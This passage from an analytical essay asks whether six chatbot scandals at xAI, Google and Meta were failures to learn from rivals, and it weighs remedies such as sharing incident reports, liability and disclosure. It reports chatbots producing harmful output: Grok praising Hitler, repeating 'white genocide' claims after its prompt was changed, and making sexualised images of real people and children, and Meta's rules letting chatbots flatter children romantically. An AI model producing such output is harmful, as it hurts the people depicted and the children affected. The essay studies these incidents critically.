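All six cases are failures when judged by rivals' aims, so that standard barely helps us tell them apart. It also depends on which rival we pick. Meta's rules would be unacceptable by the standards of Anthropic and Microsoft, which refuse erotic chat even for adults. But Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that teenagers could easily reach companions designed for erotic roleplay in xAI's chatbot, Grok. Meta's rules might look unremarkable compared with xAI's practice.

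Three cases clearly violate aims the company already had. The May replies couldn't pass as truth-seeking, so they would count as a failure even if xAI had not later disowned them (Newsday, 2025). The July posts broke the published instruction to substantiate politically incorrect claims. The images of children broke the January 2025 policy, even if some of the images of adults did not.

The day after Google paused Gemini's image feature, it said that it had never wanted pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the 1940s. There is little reason to doubt this, but the rule against judging by later statements has to apply to embarrassed companies as well as evasive ones, so Gemini isn't counted as a clear failure. If we assume that Google always wanted historically accurate pictures, there are four clear failures instead of three. Meta's case is also doubtful, because Meta hasn't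 shown that its ban on sexualising children was older than the manual.

In no case did a developer clearly break a promise to users, mainly because developers promise them so little. xAI limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. Its consumer terms also didn't cover Grok on X, where three of the four Grok episodes in the table mostly took place. The promise xAI came closest to breaking in July was its assurance in May that staff could no longer change the prompt without review.

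Whether a recurrence counts as a failure can depend on what the company had led people to expect. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes a January announcement of "technological measures" to stop Grok editing real people into revealing clothing. Grok went on producing sexualised images, but the announcement covered only its account on X. In Meta's case, it is unclear whether the minimum age of 13 set such an expectation, though parents may have taken it to mean that the company had no rules for flattering an eight-year-old.

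A feature's label can also be a promise to users. Common Sense Media found that Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even with "Kids Mode" on. None of the six cases concerns that mode, but a parent who had relied on it would have a stronger complaint than almost anyone in the table.

The column on common standards has two clear failures. The images are one, because the people in them hadn't consented. Meta's rules are the other, because a child talking to a chatbot, though a user and not a bystander, can't accept this kind of risk for themselves. Grok's antisemitic posts are doubtful because countries disagree about how much the law should restrict such speech. Official anger doesn't settle the question, since some of it was about insults to politicians. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*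 mentions insults to Turkey's president and, in a matter taken to the European Commission, to Polish politicians. The July row would be a clear failure if it included Grok's burglary advice.

### How many were missed lessons?

A case counts as a missed lesson only if a rival set a precedent, and several of the six cases don't have a good one. Rivals' chatbots had also leaned politically, but that is only a loose precedent for the rightward shift, which Musk had asked for. Google had studied the problems of earlier image generators, but it ran into one that wasn't on its list. Meta's staff had explained the danger of romantic chatbots to management, so the company didn't need to learn it from a rival.

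The "white genocide" replies somewhat resemble Gemini's images, because in both cases the developer's instructions overrode the user's request. But a much closer precedent is xAI's own incident in February, when an employee changed the prompt without a second person checking the change. xAI should have learned from that incident, and its failure to do so is a different problem from ignoring a competitor's mistake.

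The July posts and the images remain. Of the six cases, the July posts are the best candidate for a missed lesson. Tay had shown that strangers will try to corrupt a chatbot that talks in public, and xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone of whoever was posting. Given its own aims, xAI should have anticipated the result, and a filter against praising Hitler would have blocked almost nothing it wanted from Grok. However, the match with Tay isn't perfect, and xAI may have knowingly accepted some risk of extremist posts.

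The images are a weaker example of a missed lesson because xAI seems to have known so much about the risk. In September 2025, three months before the flood of images, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Safety teams at X had reportedly been warning managers as well. Unless the managers never took in the warnings, xAI probably accepted the risk rather than missed the lesson.

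The evidence supports two plausible missed lessons, only one of them strong, rather than the six ignored warnings a critic would find by judging every case by rivals' aims and treating each failure as a failure to learn. Settling the doubtful cells wouldn't change this much. Even if Google and Meta had clearly stated the relevant aims beforehand, which would make both cases failures by the company's own standard, Google would still lack a precedent and Meta would still have been warned by its own staff.

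These numbers are not evidence about the industry as a whole. The cases are famous scandals, four of them come from one company, and people argue about them because the motives are unclear. The count also misses cases where a developer learned from a rival's failure, because those produce no scandal.

The same mistake could badly distort a larger study. Suppose ten developers watch a rival's scandal and four of them have a similar one within a year. A researcher who only counts scandals would conclude that 40% failed to learn. But if two of the four wanted the behaviour and a third knowingly took the risk, only one of the four failed to learn, which is 10% of all the developers. The true figure could be higher, because some of the six without a scandal may have ignored the warning and been lucky.

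### Choosing a remedy

A developer that repeats a rival's failure because it missed the lesson needs better information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among its priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It argues that AI developers now learn such lessons "in isolation" and share them inconsistently, if at all. It proposes a centre where companies would exchange reports of incidents, near misses and defences, as companies in other high-risk sectors already do.

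Near misses may be the most valuable failures to investigate. According to The Field Guide, Cannon and Edmondson argued that organisations reliably investigate catastrophes but neglect the small failures that come first. Grok's statements casting doubt on the Holocaust in May 2025 were a small failure compared with what it posted in July. Whatever xAI's motives, its July statement was a fairly good incident report. In it, xAI named the three instructions it blamed and explained how it had tested them, so any developer whose chatbot mirrors its users' tone could run a similar test.

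*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) emphasises that collecting reports isn't enough. Somebody also has to work out why each incident happened and compare it with others, and this kind of analysis is still at an early stage for AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a register for failures of AI agents, compares the existing databases and finds that they mostly record harm, severity, the people affected and, in some cases, possible causes. One database has an optional scheme that links a system's goals to the causes of its failures. But a database would also need to record what the developer had said it wanted before the event. Without that record, researchers could easily mistake chosen behaviour for a failure to learn.

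The low-cost developer in the decision model had already estimated its risk correctly and judged it worth taking, so another report confirming the estimate wouldn't change its decision. Liability could change it by raising the cost of an incident, and customers could change it by leaving, which would reduce the benefit.

The appropriate remedy depends on who bears the harm. The women in Grok's images weren't necessarily xAI's customers and couldn't punish it by cancelling a subscription, so they need legal protection. People who dislike Grok's politics can use another chatbot, and requiring xAI to disclose its political instructions would help them choose. A US government ban on Grok's political slant would probably violate the First Amendment. No remedy is needed when a user switches on Unhinged Mode and gets insulted.

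Even for the images, the law has limits. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the Constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, that using AI doesn't change this, and that governments tend to overreach after each technological failure. It considers public pressure, reputational damage and the possibility of lawsuits "powerful incentives" for xAI to improve its safeguards. The events of January 2026 partly support this, since X restricted Grok within days of the outcry, before any state had sued. But public pressure had not solved the problem. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month, it still produced sexualised images of people after being told they hadn't consented.

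Law or liability is also needed in Meta's case, because its managers would have learned little from a competitor's incident report that their own head of child safety policy had not already written. Google needed to test Gemini's image generation better before release, and other developers could then learn from what it found. After the "white genocide" replies, xAI needed a reliable check on who could change Grok's instructions.

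The remedies also affect each other. A careless company has more reason to read about its rivals' incidents if a court can make it pay for repeating them. Shared reports can change the mind of a developer that accepted a risk because it underestimated the danger. They also make it harder for a developer to claim in court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. That may make companies hesitate to contribute, since a report about their own near miss could later become evidence against them.
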